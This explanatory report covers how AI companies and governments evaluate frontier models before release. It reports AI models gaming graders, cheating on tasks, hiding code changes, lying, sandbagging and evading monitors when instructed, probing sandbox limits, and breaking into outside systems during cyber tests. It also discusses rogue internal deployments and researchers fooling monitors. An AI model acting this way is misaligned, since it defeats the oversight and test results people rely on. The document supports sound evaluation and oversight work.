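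Companies also test for prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in a web page or email that the model will read while working for someone else. In OpenAI's internal tests, Astra failed to resist 0.21% of these attacks, about one-eighteenth of the 3.77% rate for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. Anthropic runs similar tests using an automated attacker from the security firm Gray Swan. The attacker made 200 attempts in each of 14 scenarios in which Claude was operating a computer. It succeeded twice in 2,800 attempts against Fable 5.1 and five times against the older Opus 5, a difference Anthropic describes as indistinguishable from noise.

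It is harder to find out what would count as failing. OpenAI presents most of these results as improvements on GPT-5.6 Sol, which shows that the new safeguards are better but not whether they are good enough. A model that can do more damage needs stronger safeguards than the last one just to keep the risk the same. It is clearer what companies do with the jailbreaks they find. OpenAI fixes them and tries the old attacks again on each new model.

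### Testing the model's own conduct

A model that can use a computer for hours might do harm that nobody asked for, such as lying about its work or accessing something without permission. Companies test for this by placing the model in invented situations, and they often use a second AI model to grade what it does. Anthropic ran about 4,100 simulated sessions with Sonnet 5.5 and had another model check them for eight kinds of misleading behaviour, such as flattery or claiming to have finished a task it had not.

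Anthropic based one test on a problem in training, where Claude sometimes hid code changes from the automated system grading it. Testers gave records of those sessions to Sonnet 5.5 and asked it to summarise the work, without asking about the hidden changes. It mentioned them 96.2% of the time.

OpenAI replayed more than 54,000 of its staff's coding tasks in a simulation, and Astra drew roughly half as many warnings for serious misbehaviour as GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra models must also pass an alignment evaluation and then go through a period of restricted use before staff can use them widely as coding agents. The evaluation comes earlier than most of the published promises require. OpenAI brought in stricter controls after its agents broke into the AI company Hugging Face during a cyber evaluation in July.

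The main difficulty is that a model may recognise a test and behave better than it would in real use. Companies look for signs of this in the chain of thought, the reasoning that a model writes out before it answers. OpenAI counts how often the model reasons about how it will be graded or monitored, and separately how often it acts on that reasoning in a way that makes the test result unreliable. This catches only what the model writes down, and OpenAI found Astra better than GPT-5.6 Sol at controlling its chain of thought and less likely to put incriminating information there. When OpenAI pushed Astra to evade its monitors, Astra could deliberately do badly on a test without being caught, and its sabotage sometimes went undetected too.

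Those deceptions were instructed, and OpenAI found no sign that Astra was hiding messages in ordinary-looking text. But they also weaken the evidence from the earlier steps, because a low score on a hacking or biology test is reassuring only if the model was trying. Six days after the release, OpenAI amended the card to stress that a lack of failures in its tests does not establish that the model is reliable everywhere.

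### Outside testers and the decision

External evaluators can take part at almost any of these stages. METR tests whether models could automate AI research, SecureBio looks at biology, and Gray Swan attacks the safeguards. Anthropic also names UK AISI and CAISI among the organisations that have tested its models. OpenAI gave GPT-5.5 to nearly 200 early-access partners before release, but to collect feedback on how they used the model, not to look for danger. Outside testers give their results to the company as evidence, and the companies' accounts of these tests don't describe testers having a vote on whether to release the model.

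Google DeepMind (2025) says its process ends with an explicit decision on whether the risk is acceptable. Anthropic explains its reasoning in a Risk Report every three to six months. A system card describes one model or a closely related pair, while a Risk Report covers the company's models together and weighs the threats against the protections. Anthropic's February 2026 report has separate chapters on topics such as automated research and known chemical and biological weapons. It also assesses variants that ordinary customers never see, such as a copy of Claude Opus 4.6 that refuses fewer requests.

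Anthropic shares these reports with its board and with its Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body of trustees who have no financial stake in the company and can elect some of its directors and, over time, a majority. Independent outsiders also review the reports, so the evidence reaches people whose bonuses don't depend on the launch. But sharing a report is a weaker check than requiring approval, and the trust's main power is choosing directors, which is a slow way to stop a release.

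### Claude Opus 5.5 from start to finish

Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5 in September 2026 as its most capable model for general use. Most of the results below come from the summary of the system card on Anthropic's website. The company tested the underlying model without the additional safeguards in its products.

Anthropic has two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons. A model reaches CB-1 if it could significantly help someone with a basic technical background make a known type of weapon. It reaches CB-2 if it could substitute for the rare experts that even a well-funded team would need to develop a new type.

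Anthropic treats Opus 5.5 as having reached CB-1 because the model is broadly as capable as earlier ones that the company had already put in this category as a precaution. In its summary for Mythos 5.1, Anthropic acknowledged that it was difficult to say with full confidence whether any model passes this threshold. It assumes that these models do, and deploys the protections that CB-1 requires, including classifiers that block dangerous requests as they arrive.

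For CB-2, the burden of proof is reversed. Anthropic had already placed Mythos 5.1 below the threshold, and Opus 5.5 performed about as well across the tests for new weapons. Expert red teamers then checked whether Opus 5.5 had improved on the weaknesses that kept Mythos 5.1 below the threshold, and found no improvement. Opus 5.5 struggled to come up with new ideas. It sometimes misrepresented the scientific literature because it relied on abstracts, and it made scientific errors that users outside the field did not notice. Anthropic concluded that the model could not replace scarce experts.

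That conclusion depends heavily on the judgement of a few specialists. *Review of the CB Risk Determination in the Claude Mythos 5.1*, an independent assessment of the public evidence for the earlier model, drew attention to Anthropic's reliance on tests that people have to run. The newest automated CB-2 test its authors knew of was an RNA sequence design task from May 2026. Human tests are probably the better guide to something as vague as scientific judgement, but outsiders cannot rerun them.

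The wording of CB-2 also affects the result. In the spring, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz complained in *Claude Opus 4.8* that Anthropic had narrowed the threshold. It had covered models that could "significantly help threat actors" with new weapons, and it now covers only those that can substitute for world-leading specialists. Anthropic called the change a revision in its policy document but a clarification in the Opus 4.8 system card. Mowshowitz objected that the new version assumes expertise is the only obstacle that matters. In June, Anthropic acknowledged in its *Claude Fable 5* system card that Mythos 5 without safeguards "can significantly uplift well-resourced threat actors", but still placed it below CB-2. By that description, Mythos 5 appears to meet the older version of the threshold.

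The narrower version has some merit. Any good research assistant would significantly help a team of scientists, including a malicious one, so a threshold based on such help might soon cover every capable model and no longer distinguish between them. Besides applying the threshold, Anthropic gave Opus 5.5 the broader biology safeguards it had designed for Fable 5, which restrict some research that could be used for good or harm. It released Sonnet 5.5 without them, having judged it well below Opus 5.5 at this kind of work. In practice, then, there is a middle tier between CB-1 and CB-2, which a customer would notice more than either label.

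Anthropic asked whether AI had caused a sustained doubling in the pace of its own AI research, and whether Opus 5.5 could substitute for its research scientists and engineers. It answered no to both. Part of the evidence was an internal test made from engineering problems its staff had solved. Opus 5.5 scored 55.8%, and Anthropic thinks a model able to replace its researchers would score about 85%. METR's outside testing was consistent with this.

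A gap of 29 points is comfortable for now, but the 85% mark is Anthropic's own estimate, and a researcher's job involves more than solving problems that somebody has already picked out and solved. The question about doubling has a different weakness. The company would have to watch the faster pace continue for a while before calling it sustained, and by then what the threshold is supposed to warn about would be under way.

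One test of the model's conduct measured how often Opus 5.5 tried to get out of a sandbox, a walled-off computer environment with only the access that a task requires. Another Claude model acted as the investigator and built scenarios to tempt it. Opus 5.5 tried to cross a boundary in 1.5% of cases. Anthropic rated all of these attempts low in severity because the model only read things it should not have, stopped when it met a stronger barrier, and reported what it had done.

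A more worrying test gave the model a secret harmful task to carry out during an assigned job, while an automated monitor watched. The monitor almost always caught Opus 5.5 when it could read the model's reasoning. When the reasoning was hidden, Opus 5.5 succeeded 49% of the time on one such test, compared with 6% for Haiku 5.5. Anthropic points out that its real monitors do read the reasoning, so its confidence depends on models continuing to reason honestly and openly. OpenAI found this tendency weakening in Astra.

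Anthropic rated the alignment risk as "low". This is the risk that the model does serious harm by acting in ways the company did not intend. In July, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 had still rated this risk "very low" for the company's most capable public model. Anthropic raised the rating in its August Risk Report, after disclosing that models had misbehaved during cybersecurity tests. It raised the rating because of these incidents, which its planned tests had not led it to expect, and it decided that Opus 5.5 did not raise the risk further. The rating covers only alignment risk. Anthropic separately estimated the risk from known chemical and biological weapons as "low but not negligible" for Mythos 5.1 with protections in place.

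The model's own refusals were less impressive. Anthropic gave Opus 5.5 61 hacking requests that break its rules, such as requests to write malicious software, ten times each, and the model refused 81.0%. It also refused 79.5% of 112 harmful tasks that involved using a computer. Haiku 5.5, a far weaker model, did slightly better on both. These figures exclude the product's other protections, but they show why Anthropic could not rely on refusal training alone. It released the model to the public with the CB-1 protections and the extra biology safeguards.

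### What the other companies publish

The other large American developers publish similar documents, which vary in age and detail. Google DeepMind's *Model cards* page lists a card for its newest flagship, Gemini 4 Argon, updated on 13 October 2026. The Gemini 3 Pro report, from the previous generation, sets out the areas of risk the company assesses. Meta's entry in the table below is older still. Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025) examined the card for Llama 4, which Meta has since replaced, and found little detail on cyberattacks and no figures.

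| Company | Document | Severe risks covered | Standard and detail |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | GPT-6 Astra card, September 2026 | Hacking, jailbreaks for biological and other harm, misaligned behaviour | Reached the Critical level for hacking; Gray Swan took part in prompt injection tests |
| Google DeepMind | Gemini 3 Pro report; Argon has a newer card | Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; hacking; AI research; harmful manipulation; misalignment (exploratory) | Critical Capability Levels, with Tracked Capability Levels added in some areas in April 2026 |
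| Meta | Llama 4 card, 2025 | Automated cyberattacks, finding and exploiting security flaws | Describes the kinds of cyber test without giving results |
| xAI | Grok 4.20 card, April 2026 | Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; hacking; harmful manipulation; loss of control | xAI's own Frontier Artificial Intelligence Framework; single-agent tests unless stated |

The companies' risk categories are similar, but they do not provide a reliable way to compare models. "Critical" at OpenAI and "Critical Capability Level" at Google DeepMind sound alike, but each company wrote its own definition and chose its own tests. Anthropic's CB-2 has no exact equivalent at either company. Google DeepMind and xAI both assess harmful manipulation as a danger in its own right, while Anthropic places it under the compliance framework, outside the Responsible Scaling Policy.

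How long outside testers had with a model matters as much as the categories. SecureBio's account of GPT-5.5 is a good example of what to publish. In a few lines it gives the number of checkpoints, the dates of access and the setting of the biology filter, so a reader can work out that the testers had eight days and finished two weeks before the card appeared. Anthropic's general list of the bodies it has worked with, which includes UK AISI and CAISI, does not show which model each one received or for how long. Companies could add those details for every outside tester with little effort and without revealing anything about how to build a weapon.

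### Evaluators inside the company

An outsider with eight days of access to a model can see how it responds to prompts, but not how engineers trained it, which checkpoints they rejected, or what staff noticed while using it. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, an essay of 12 September 2026, Amodei called for embedded evaluators (outsiders who work inside an AI company) and committed Anthropic to hosting them without waiting for its rivals. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, pledged that his company would match the commitment.

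Embedding evaluators in a company could help most with timing. They could test the final checkpoint instead of an early one, and could check a repaired safeguard before launch, which UK AISI was unable to do properly with GPT-5.5. They might also hear staff debate a borderline result. With Opus 5.5, outsiders know that Anthropic put the model below CB-2, but not whether any of the company's experts disagreed.

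Embedded evaluators who work beside a company's engineers for months may come to see things as the engineers do, and a confidentiality agreement could stop them from publishing their most important findings. Anthropic's summary of the Opus 5.5 tests, published after the pledge, names METR as an outside tester but mentions no embedded evaluator. Nobody outside the two companies will be able to tell whether the pledge has changed a decision unless embedded evaluators can publish under their own names and list which models they saw and when.

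## What company test reports leave out

In a system card, a company normally lists the tests it ran, gives some of the scores and concludes that the model was fit to release. To check that conclusion, a reader also needs to know what score would have reversed it, how hard the testers tried, which version of the model they tested, and what they found but kept private.

### How outsiders grade the companies

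The summer edition of the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) covers nine companies and 37 indicators, using evidence up to 3 June. Seven outside experts, including the computer scientist Stuart Russell, graded the companies in six areas, and the institute averaged the grades. The table shows the published grades overall and for the two areas closest to testing.

| Company | Overall | Risk assessment | Information sharing |
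|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ | C+ | B+ |
| OpenAI | C | C+ | B- |
| Google DeepMind | C | C+ | B- |
| Meta | D+ | D+ | D+ |
| Z.ai | D- | F | D |
| Alibaba Cloud | D- | F | D |
| xAI | F | D- | D |
| DeepSeek | F | F | D- |
| Mistral | F | F | D- |

Every company's grade for sharing information was at least as high as its grade for assessing risk, so the panel apparently thought less of the tests than of the disclosure. But the institute also gives companies credit for publishing things like the standing instructions in their products, and Anthropic's B+ doesn't mean a reader could reconstruct its test results. The institute keeps each expert's grades confidential, so outsiders can't see how much the experts disagreed.

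*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025), by researchers from Stanford and other universities, measured only openness. It scored 13 companies on 100 kinds of disclosure, from training data to energy use. The average was about 41 out of 100, down from 58 the year before. IBM scored 95 and xAI 14, while a middle group that included Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI averaged 36. The researchers had changed many of the indicators since 2024, so part of the fall may be due to stricter criteria.

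The companies reviewed ran plenty of tests but rarely gave enough detail for anyone else to repeat them. None adequately disclosed how far its training data overlapped with its test questions. In a test of dangerous knowledge, such overlap makes a model look more dangerous than it is, which is the safer mistake. But a model that has trained on the trick questions in a refusal test will look better protected than it is.

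### A checklist for biology tests

Neither index is detailed enough to show whether a particular biology score is meaningful. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues, 2025) sets out a reporting standard for that purpose, written after consulting 23 experts from government, AI companies, universities and civil society. Its 28 criteria include stating the exact model version, the number of questions and how human experts did on the same test. The standard covers chemical and biological benchmarks but not uplift trials or red teaming, and it assesses how well a company reports a test rather than how good the test is.

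In *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?*, Reed, McCaslin and Righetti (2025) applied the standard to the model cards for OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 and Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Pro. For most tests, two of the three researchers graded the reporting separately, then all three settled the disagreements and invited the companies to object. OpenAI at least partly met 11 of the 20 criteria that applied to one of its tests, but only 8 of 22 for another. Anthropic's best result was 11 of 23, and Google DeepMind's was 5 of 19.

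Together, the companies at least partly met 16 of the 23 criteria, so each could improve a good deal by copying the others. None met the remaining seven. No company printed a sample question, fully described its elicitation, or said what result would have proved its conclusion wrong.

All three graders had helped write the standard, and the cards came out before it existed. The cards also date from spring 2025, several generations of models ago, so the scores are weak evidence of how cards from 2026 would do.

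### The score that would have changed the decision

If a company reports that its model scored 62% on a biology test and concludes that the model would not much help a novice, a reader can't tell whether 70%, 95%, or any score at all would have changed that conclusion. Anthropic did better with Opus 5.5's engineering test, where it published its 85% threshold for replacing researchers alongside the score, so readers can dispute the threshold itself.

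In biology, Reed and colleagues treat human expert performance as a natural bar, because a model that does worse than experts is easier to rule out as a danger. That bar no longer helps with the strongest models. In its *GPT-5.6 Sol Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026), SecureBio found that the model outscored every human expert on all of the group's four knowledge benchmarks. To call such a model safe enough, a company has to rely on longer tasks, red teaming and expert judgement, where a passing score is harder to define.

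A company could still announce in advance, for example, that it would apply its higher threshold if anyone in an uplift trial produced a complete laboratory protocol. If that criterion turned out to be too strict or too lenient, the company would have to explain publicly why it was changing it. That would be awkward, but it would let outsiders tell whether the change was a correction or an excuse.

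METR has seen more of Anthropic's evidence than the public has, and it was not always convinced. Anthropic argued in its February 2026 Risk Report that the catastrophic risk from its models automating research was very low. METR concluded in its *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) that Anthropic had not adequately supported this claim. The risk could still be very low. METR was more favorable about Anthropic's separate report on the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6. In its *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026), it judged that Anthropic had generally presented the evidence clearly, though more analysis would have helped in places.

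Even when a test result is clear, the company may not have a clear way to act on it when deciding whether to release the model. The Future of Life Institute found it unclear which body inside Google DeepMind could halt a deployment without executives' agreement. It urged OpenAI to prevent its leaders from overriding its Safety Advisory Group, and it found no procedure at xAI that links crossing a threshold to release decisions.

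Better reporting formats won't necessarily fix this. *Evaluation Cards* (2026), a newer proposal for presenting test results, deliberately leaves open whether a score is good enough for safety, because that depends on the use and the jurisdiction. STREAM goes a little further by asking how much time the company had to interpret the results before deployment, and whether there was notable disagreement about what they meant. Companies could answer both questions without helping anyone build a weapon.

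### How hard the testers tried

A small choice in test design can hide a difference between models, as in OpenAI's o3 card. On a virology troubleshooting test, o3 and the older o1 both scored 59%, which suggested no progress. OpenAI had used an easier format in which the model picks a single correct answer. SecureBio, which designed the test, recommends asking for all the correct answers, and when it tested the models that way, o3 scored 44% and o1 scored 35%. The single-answer format was probably too easy to show the difference. Readers of the card had no reason to suspect this, because the recommended method came out only later.

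Google DeepMind compared Gemini 2.5 Pro with earlier Gemini models but not with people. Reed and colleagues added human scores from other publications and found that the model beat the experts on three of six tests and was plausibly level with them on the rest, though the experts had taken a harder version of one of the six. A government shown only Google DeepMind's comparison would learn that the model had improved on its predecessors, but not that its scores were comparable to a virologist's.

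Anthropic tested Opus 4 on 33 private questions about biological weapons and published no examples, so readers couldn't tell whether the model had to recall facts or plan something difficult.

*Frontier Lag* (2026), an audit of how academics report AI abilities, argues that a claim about what a model can do applies only to one test setup unless it includes details of the elicitation, meaning the methods used to draw out the model's abilities. It cites METR's finding that, on some tasks, better elicitation changed the results much more than switching to a newer version of the model.

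Scoring choices can matter even more. When METR tested GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026, it tried to estimate the model's time horizon, which is how long a skilled person would need for tasks that the model completes half the time. GPT-5.6 Sol often cheated, for example by extracting hidden source code that contained the expected answer. Counting the cheating as failure gave a time horizon of about 11 hours. Discarding those attempts gave 71 hours, and counting them as successes gave more than 270 hours. METR published all three figures and said it trusted none of them. Publishing only the first, which follows METR's standard method, would have made the result look far more reliable than it was.

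### Which copy of the model they tested

Companies keep changing a model while outsiders test it. SecureBio had several checkpoints of GPT-5.6 Sol and reported results for one that "was stated to be the representative launch candidate". It presumably chose that wording because it had to take OpenAI's word for this. METR's access was better in this respect, because OpenAI gave it the final checkpoint as well as a reduced-safeguard version.

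More time for testing can make this problem worse. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026) point out in *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* that a model may change significantly during a 20-business-day test period. Testers who start early enough to be thorough may therefore end up testing a version that is never released. They could instead run the long tests on an early copy and repeat a short selection on the final one. If the scores on the repeated tests match, the long results probably still hold. The company would need to publish both sets of results and identify the checkpoint used for each.

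It is especially easy to test safeguards too early, because engineers can keep adjusting filters until release. Transformer reported that UK AISI's experts took only six hours to find a GPT-5.5 jailbreak, which OpenAI then repaired too late for the institute to check the fix. OpenAI had other outside red teams attack the final configuration, and says it blocked every verified high-severity cyber jailbreak.

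SecureBio tested GPT-5.6 Sol's biology safeguards only after OpenAI had released the model to a limited group on 26 June. The model refused 66% of the high-risk prompts, while the best models on this test refuse over 90%. It answered 99% of the harmless prompts, so OpenAI had room to make the filters stricter. A limited release is a reasonable time to find such a problem, but the result came too late to affect the decision to start it.

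### What companies hold back, and why

Companies have good reason to withhold some information. Full transcripts of a biology test might name dangerous pathogens or describe a way around the safeguards, and details of training could help a competitor. McCaslin and colleagues recommend that a company show these details to an independent body, such as a government institute, instead of publishing them, and include that body's statement in the system card. Reed and colleagues gave full credit for information withheld in this way.

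SecureBio published one alarming finding in a way that gives readers a rough idea of the risk but tells criminals almost nothing useful. Companies that make DNA to order screen requests for dangerous sequences. SecureBio reported that the reduced-safeguard version of GPT-5.6 Sol usually found a known way past one commercial screening program. SecureBio said the method would be inconvenient in practice and did not describe it.

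Security can't explain all the gaps, though. Disclosing how many questions a test had, or how well human experts did on it, doesn't help an attacker. Security also doesn't explain why some subjects get so little space. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *GPT-5.6*, complained that OpenAI's card lacked the work on alignment he would expect from Anthropic. He still found enough in it to see that GPT-5.6 Sol lied and overstepped users' restrictions, so OpenAI had not hidden those failings. In *Anthropic Risk Report* (2026), Mowshowitz also criticised Anthropic for leaving cyberattacks out of the main dangers in its August report. He understood the argument that they are not catastrophic enough on their own, but thought the company needed to deal with them anyway.

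Readers can judge an omission better if someone describes what is missing. After METR published its evaluation of GPT-5 in 2025, Lucas Sato of METR posted an online comment listing what had been cut: details of a checklist of assurances from OpenAI, some longer extracts of the model's reasoning, and background on an interim report. He said none of the cuts had affected METR's conclusions or tone. Readers still have to trust METR about that, though METR, unlike OpenAI, does not sell the model.

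### What external evaluators can see and say

Charnock and colleagues separate three things a company can give an evaluator: access to the model, information about it, and time. With black-box access, the evaluator sends prompts and reads the answers. With white-box access, the evaluator can also inspect the model's internal calculations and retrain it, which may bring out dangerous abilities that prompting doesn't reveal. Grey-box access falls between the two. Even METR's fairly generous access to GPT-5.6 Sol, which included the model's raw reasoning and a version without refusals, counts as black-box in this scheme.

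The researchers would give evaluators more access to models that could be more dangerous. Black-box access might be enough for a minor update, while a significant jump in ability would call for grey-box access and substantial information about the model. They suggest white-box access mainly for step-changes in ability, or when the decision to release depends on the evaluators' results. Companies are right to worry about theft, because an evaluator who sees enough of a model's internal numbers could work out parts of its design. The researchers think companies could mostly prevent this by keeping the weights on their own servers and recording what evaluators do. That sounds plausible for a few trusted groups, though it would take up staff time in the weeks before a launch, when the company has the least to spare.

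Time is the easiest of the three to compare. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI treats at least 20 business days as appropriate for most evaluations. Apollo Research and UK AISI had less than a week to test Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5. According to Charnock and colleagues, evaluators with three weeks or less usually can't design new tests or rerun failed ones, so they mainly find obvious problems. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) reports little consensus on what external evaluations should cover, or on how companies should disclose and act on the results.

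Companies can also restrict what outside evaluators publish. METR tested GPT-5.6 Sol under a confidentiality agreement and needed OpenAI's approval to publish its account. They informally understood that OpenAI would check only for confidential information, and METR did not change its conclusions. But OpenAI had the legal right to block any conclusion about risk that depended on non-public information. METR warned readers that its work "shouldn't be interpreted as robust formal oversight".

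A month earlier, METR had obtained better terms for a different project, its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026). Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI shared their most capable internal models and gave up the right to approve the final publication. They could still redact their own non-public information. They could also leave the project silently before approving any of it for release, so readers can't tell whether any other company took part and withdrew.

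METR also admitted that it depends on good relations with the companies. It sometimes left out unflattering claims that were neither "solidly defensible nor particularly relevant", and it tried not to invite comparisons between companies. These compromises are mild, but they suggest that a better contract would solve only part of the problem, because an evaluator that wants to be invited back has a reason to soften its criticism whatever the contract allows.

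### Testing before release can come too late

Companies use their newest models internally before releasing them. In its spring project, METR studied whether AI agents used this way inside the four companies could start a "rogue deployment", meaning a group of agents running without human knowledge or permission. METR concluded that in February and March 2026 the agents could plausibly have started a small one, but could not have made it robust against a serious effort by the company to shut it down. METR expected a robust rogue deployment to become more plausible within months.

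A test just before launch would miss much of this danger, because by then the agents may already have been working on the company's network for some time. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) argues that periodic assessments of a whole company are much more promising for this kind of risk than examining one model at its public release. Company-wide assessments also let evaluators examine the company's monitoring. One METR researcher spent weeks inside Anthropic acting as a misbehaving model, and disabled or fooled the company's monitors with modest effort. Monitors that could also read his notes would have caught him almost immediately. This is somewhat reassuring because current models do their difficult planning in writing.

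Periodic assessment could miss a much stronger model that a company trains and starts using the day after the assessors leave. It would therefore need to be combined with a test that each new model must pass before staff use it widely. The Future of Life Institute, based on evidence it had gathered by 3 June, similarly recommended that OpenAI assess the risks of internal use before allowing it broadly.

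In July, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data for other developers, during a cyber evaluation. Anthropic disclosed the same month that its own models had reached real outside systems during cybersecurity tests. In both cases, the testing caused the harm. A hacking test typically gives a capable model tools, a target and weaker safeguards than customers get, so it may be the most dangerous thing anyone has done with that model so far. The company can't use the system card to warn people about an accident during these tests, because it is still collecting results for the card.

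OpenAI tightened its controls afterwards. Its Astra models have to pass an alignment evaluation and go through a period of restricted use before staff can use them widely as coding agents. It also isolated its systems more strictly and added monitors that alert people who can stop a job. Anthropic raised its estimate of alignment risk from "very low" to "low". In September both companies promised to host embedded evaluators, who could in principle check how a test is set up before anyone runs it.

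Some people also want more public information about internal use. In October, the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation proposed requiring companies to disclose how they use AI to develop new models (DiMolfetta, 2026, *Policy proposal would require firms to disclose how they use AI*). The same month, METR reported that one of its staff and a colleague from Redwood Research, an AI safety group, had spent three weeks attacking the internal monitoring system meant to catch OpenAI's agents misbehaving. They found several new vulnerabilities in it.

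## What the access agreements give the government

Five American AI developers have agreed to let CAISI test their models. President Trump's June 2026 executive order set up a separate voluntary process for models with strong hacking abilities, and UK AISI has its own arrangements with the companies. Government testers get access to unreleased models through these arrangements, but so little of the terms is public that it is often hard to tell whether a company has promised to do something or just does it.

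### The CAISI agreements

OpenAI and Anthropic signed access agreements with CAISI's predecessor in August 2024, and Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI signed with CAISI in May 2026. Nearly all public information about the agreements comes from official announcements. According to NIST, they let CAISI evaluate models before and after public release and do related research. Testing after release is useful because companies keep adjusting their filters and users keep finding new jailbreaks. NIST's announcement does not mention any requirement for companies to tell CAISI when a model changes.

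CAISI can also test models in classified settings, with evaluators from other agencies. For example, a nuclear weapons specialist could check whether a model's answer was right without revealing the correct answer to the company.

Developers "frequently" give CAISI versions of their models with weakened or missing safeguards, but it is unclear from that word whether the agreements require them to. If a company sent only the finished product, with every filter on, outsiders couldn't tell whether it had broken its agreement or just given less access than usual.

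CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations by May 2026, or about two a month since the first agreements. NIST did not break the total down by company or by whether the tests took place before or after release. A two-day check and a six-week study might each count as one evaluation.

Besides providing safety information, this testing lets officials learn how good American models are before foreign governments do. NIST lists a clear understanding of "the state of international AI competition" among the benefits. That early knowledge may help explain why an administration hostile to AI regulation kept the agreements it inherited.

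The agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic have changed since 2024. A spokesperson quoted in Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* described the partnerships as "ongoing", with "updated MOUs" (memoranda of understanding). NIST says the new terms reflect the commerce secretary's directives and the administration's AI Action Plan. Neither account describes any changed clause, so the two companies may now be giving the government either more access than in 2024 or less.

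None of the five agreements' texts appears to be public. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a briefing for members of Congress, points out that the agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic provided no public transparency about testing and left out other leading developers. Companies can fairly keep their models' designs secret, but they could disclose how many days' notice they give, or whether CAISI may publish its results, without helping a competitor.

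The announcements do not include exit terms. The 2024 memoranda were not legally binding, so presumably either side could leave them, and the same may be true of the newer agreements. A company that wanted to avoid publicity about leaving could also stay in and send fewer models. CAISI has made no public promise to test every model it receives, so a model could go on sale untested if the office was too busy.

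It is also unclear who in government may see the results. Staff at the centre, by then called CAISSI, were recently asked to report informally to a White House office, according to PBS News' *AP sources* (2026). A company that agreed to share a model with a standards agency might not have expected that.

### The June 2026 order, step by step

Trump's order told the Treasury, the NSA and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) to design a process within 60 days. CAISI does not appear in the text. Its parent body, NIST, appears only as the channel through which those agencies consult the commerce secretary. For a company with a new model, the White House text provides for these steps:

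1. The agencies build a classified benchmark, a set of tests for advanced hacking ability, and decide what result makes a model a "covered frontier model".
2. The company asks the government whether a model it is developing qualifies. The director of the NSA decides, after consulting officials including the National Cyber Director, the president's science adviser and the head of CISA.
3. If the model qualifies, the company can give the government access for up to 30 days before it plans to release the model to "other trusted partners".
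4. The company and the government together select trusted partners for early access, to promote "secure innovation" and to strengthen the cybersecurity of critical infrastructure, such as power and water systems.

The benchmark covers only hacking. A model that could help someone make a dangerous biological virus but was poor at breaking into computers would fall outside the process, so early government testing of it would depend on the CAISI agreements.

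It makes sense to keep the tests secret, because published hacking challenges could help attackers, and a company could train its model to do well or badly on them. But keeping the threshold secret also means companies can't be sure whether their models meet it. The law firm Latham & Watkins' *President Trump Signs Executive Order Establishing AI Cybersecurity and Frontier Model Framework* (2026) warns that the government may never disclose the threshold, so developers of capable models should expect to have to ask. Another law firm, Ropes & Gray (2026), adds that the criteria won't go through the public comment process that federal standards normally do.

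Ropes & Gray also thinks it significant that an intelligence agency makes the final decision. The NSA probably knows more about hacking than any civilian office, which is a strong reason to give it the job. It also gathers intelligence from foreign networks, and a month with a powerful hacking model that almost nobody else has would help it do that. The order requires "appropriate" limits on use and disclosure, but lets the agencies decide what is appropriate. Foreign developers may be especially reluctant to send a model to an American spy agency.

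The 30 days are a maximum, so a company that gave the government two days would still meet the order's terms. The order doesn't limit how long the NSA director may take to decide whether a model is covered, so the whole process could last longer than 30 days.

Because the period ends when trusted partners get the model, testing could start well before general release. If partners were to get a model on 1 October and the public on 1 November, the government could begin on 1 September. That timing works well for finding out what a model can do but less well for testing safeguards, because the filters may still change and the order does not provide for retesting the final version. The order also does not specify whether the government should get a version with reduced safeguards or the model's weights.

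People with quite different politics worry about the choice of partners. A partner gets a head start in finding and fixing security holes in its own systems, and perhaps an advantage over its competitors. Juan Londoño of the libertarian Cato Institute, quoted in Tom's Hardware's *Trump signs AI executive order seeking 30-day government access to frontier models*, feared "potential weaponization against companies" in conflict with the administration. *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, from the left-leaning Center for American Progress, gives a hypothetical example in which officials accept the Republican National Committee as a partner before an election and reject its Democratic counterpart. Such a choice would fit poorly with the order's stated purpose, but the order does not define "trusted partners", and officials could choose them in secret.

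Involving the government in choosing partners also has benefits, because a company choosing alone might favour its largest customers, while officials may know which water utility or hospital network is easiest to attack. Publishing the criteria, and eventually the list of partners, would keep most of those benefits and make favouritism easier to spot.

Companies that take part also have to trust the government with confidential information. The Congressional Research Service notes that hackers could target federal systems that hold sensitive details of many models, and that companies may face more probing questions about how they built and trained their models. The order promises to protect intellectual property, but its final section says that nobody can enforce the order against the United States in court, so a company whose design leaked would need to sue under a separate contract or another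 law.

The licensing clause provides that nothing in the order's section on frontier models "shall be construed to authorize" a mandatory licence, preclearance or permit. Officials therefore can't cite that section as their authority for a licensing scheme, but they can still use powers they have under other laws, such as the export controls they soon applied to Anthropic's models. A later section of the order expressly preserves those powers. Sacks therefore overstated the clause's effect when he said that the order "expressly forbids" licensing.

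The order requires the agencies to design a process but places no obligations on the companies. According to the Congressional Research Service, the process could miss a dangerous model if a major developer declines to take part, the criteria are too narrow, or the review is too short to find the problem.

### The 90-day draft

Trump had planned to sign an order on 21 May but postponed the signing, objecting to "certain aspects" of the text. According to Roll Call's *Executive order sets voluntary cyber reviews for advanced AI*, he did not want to get in the way of the American lead over China.

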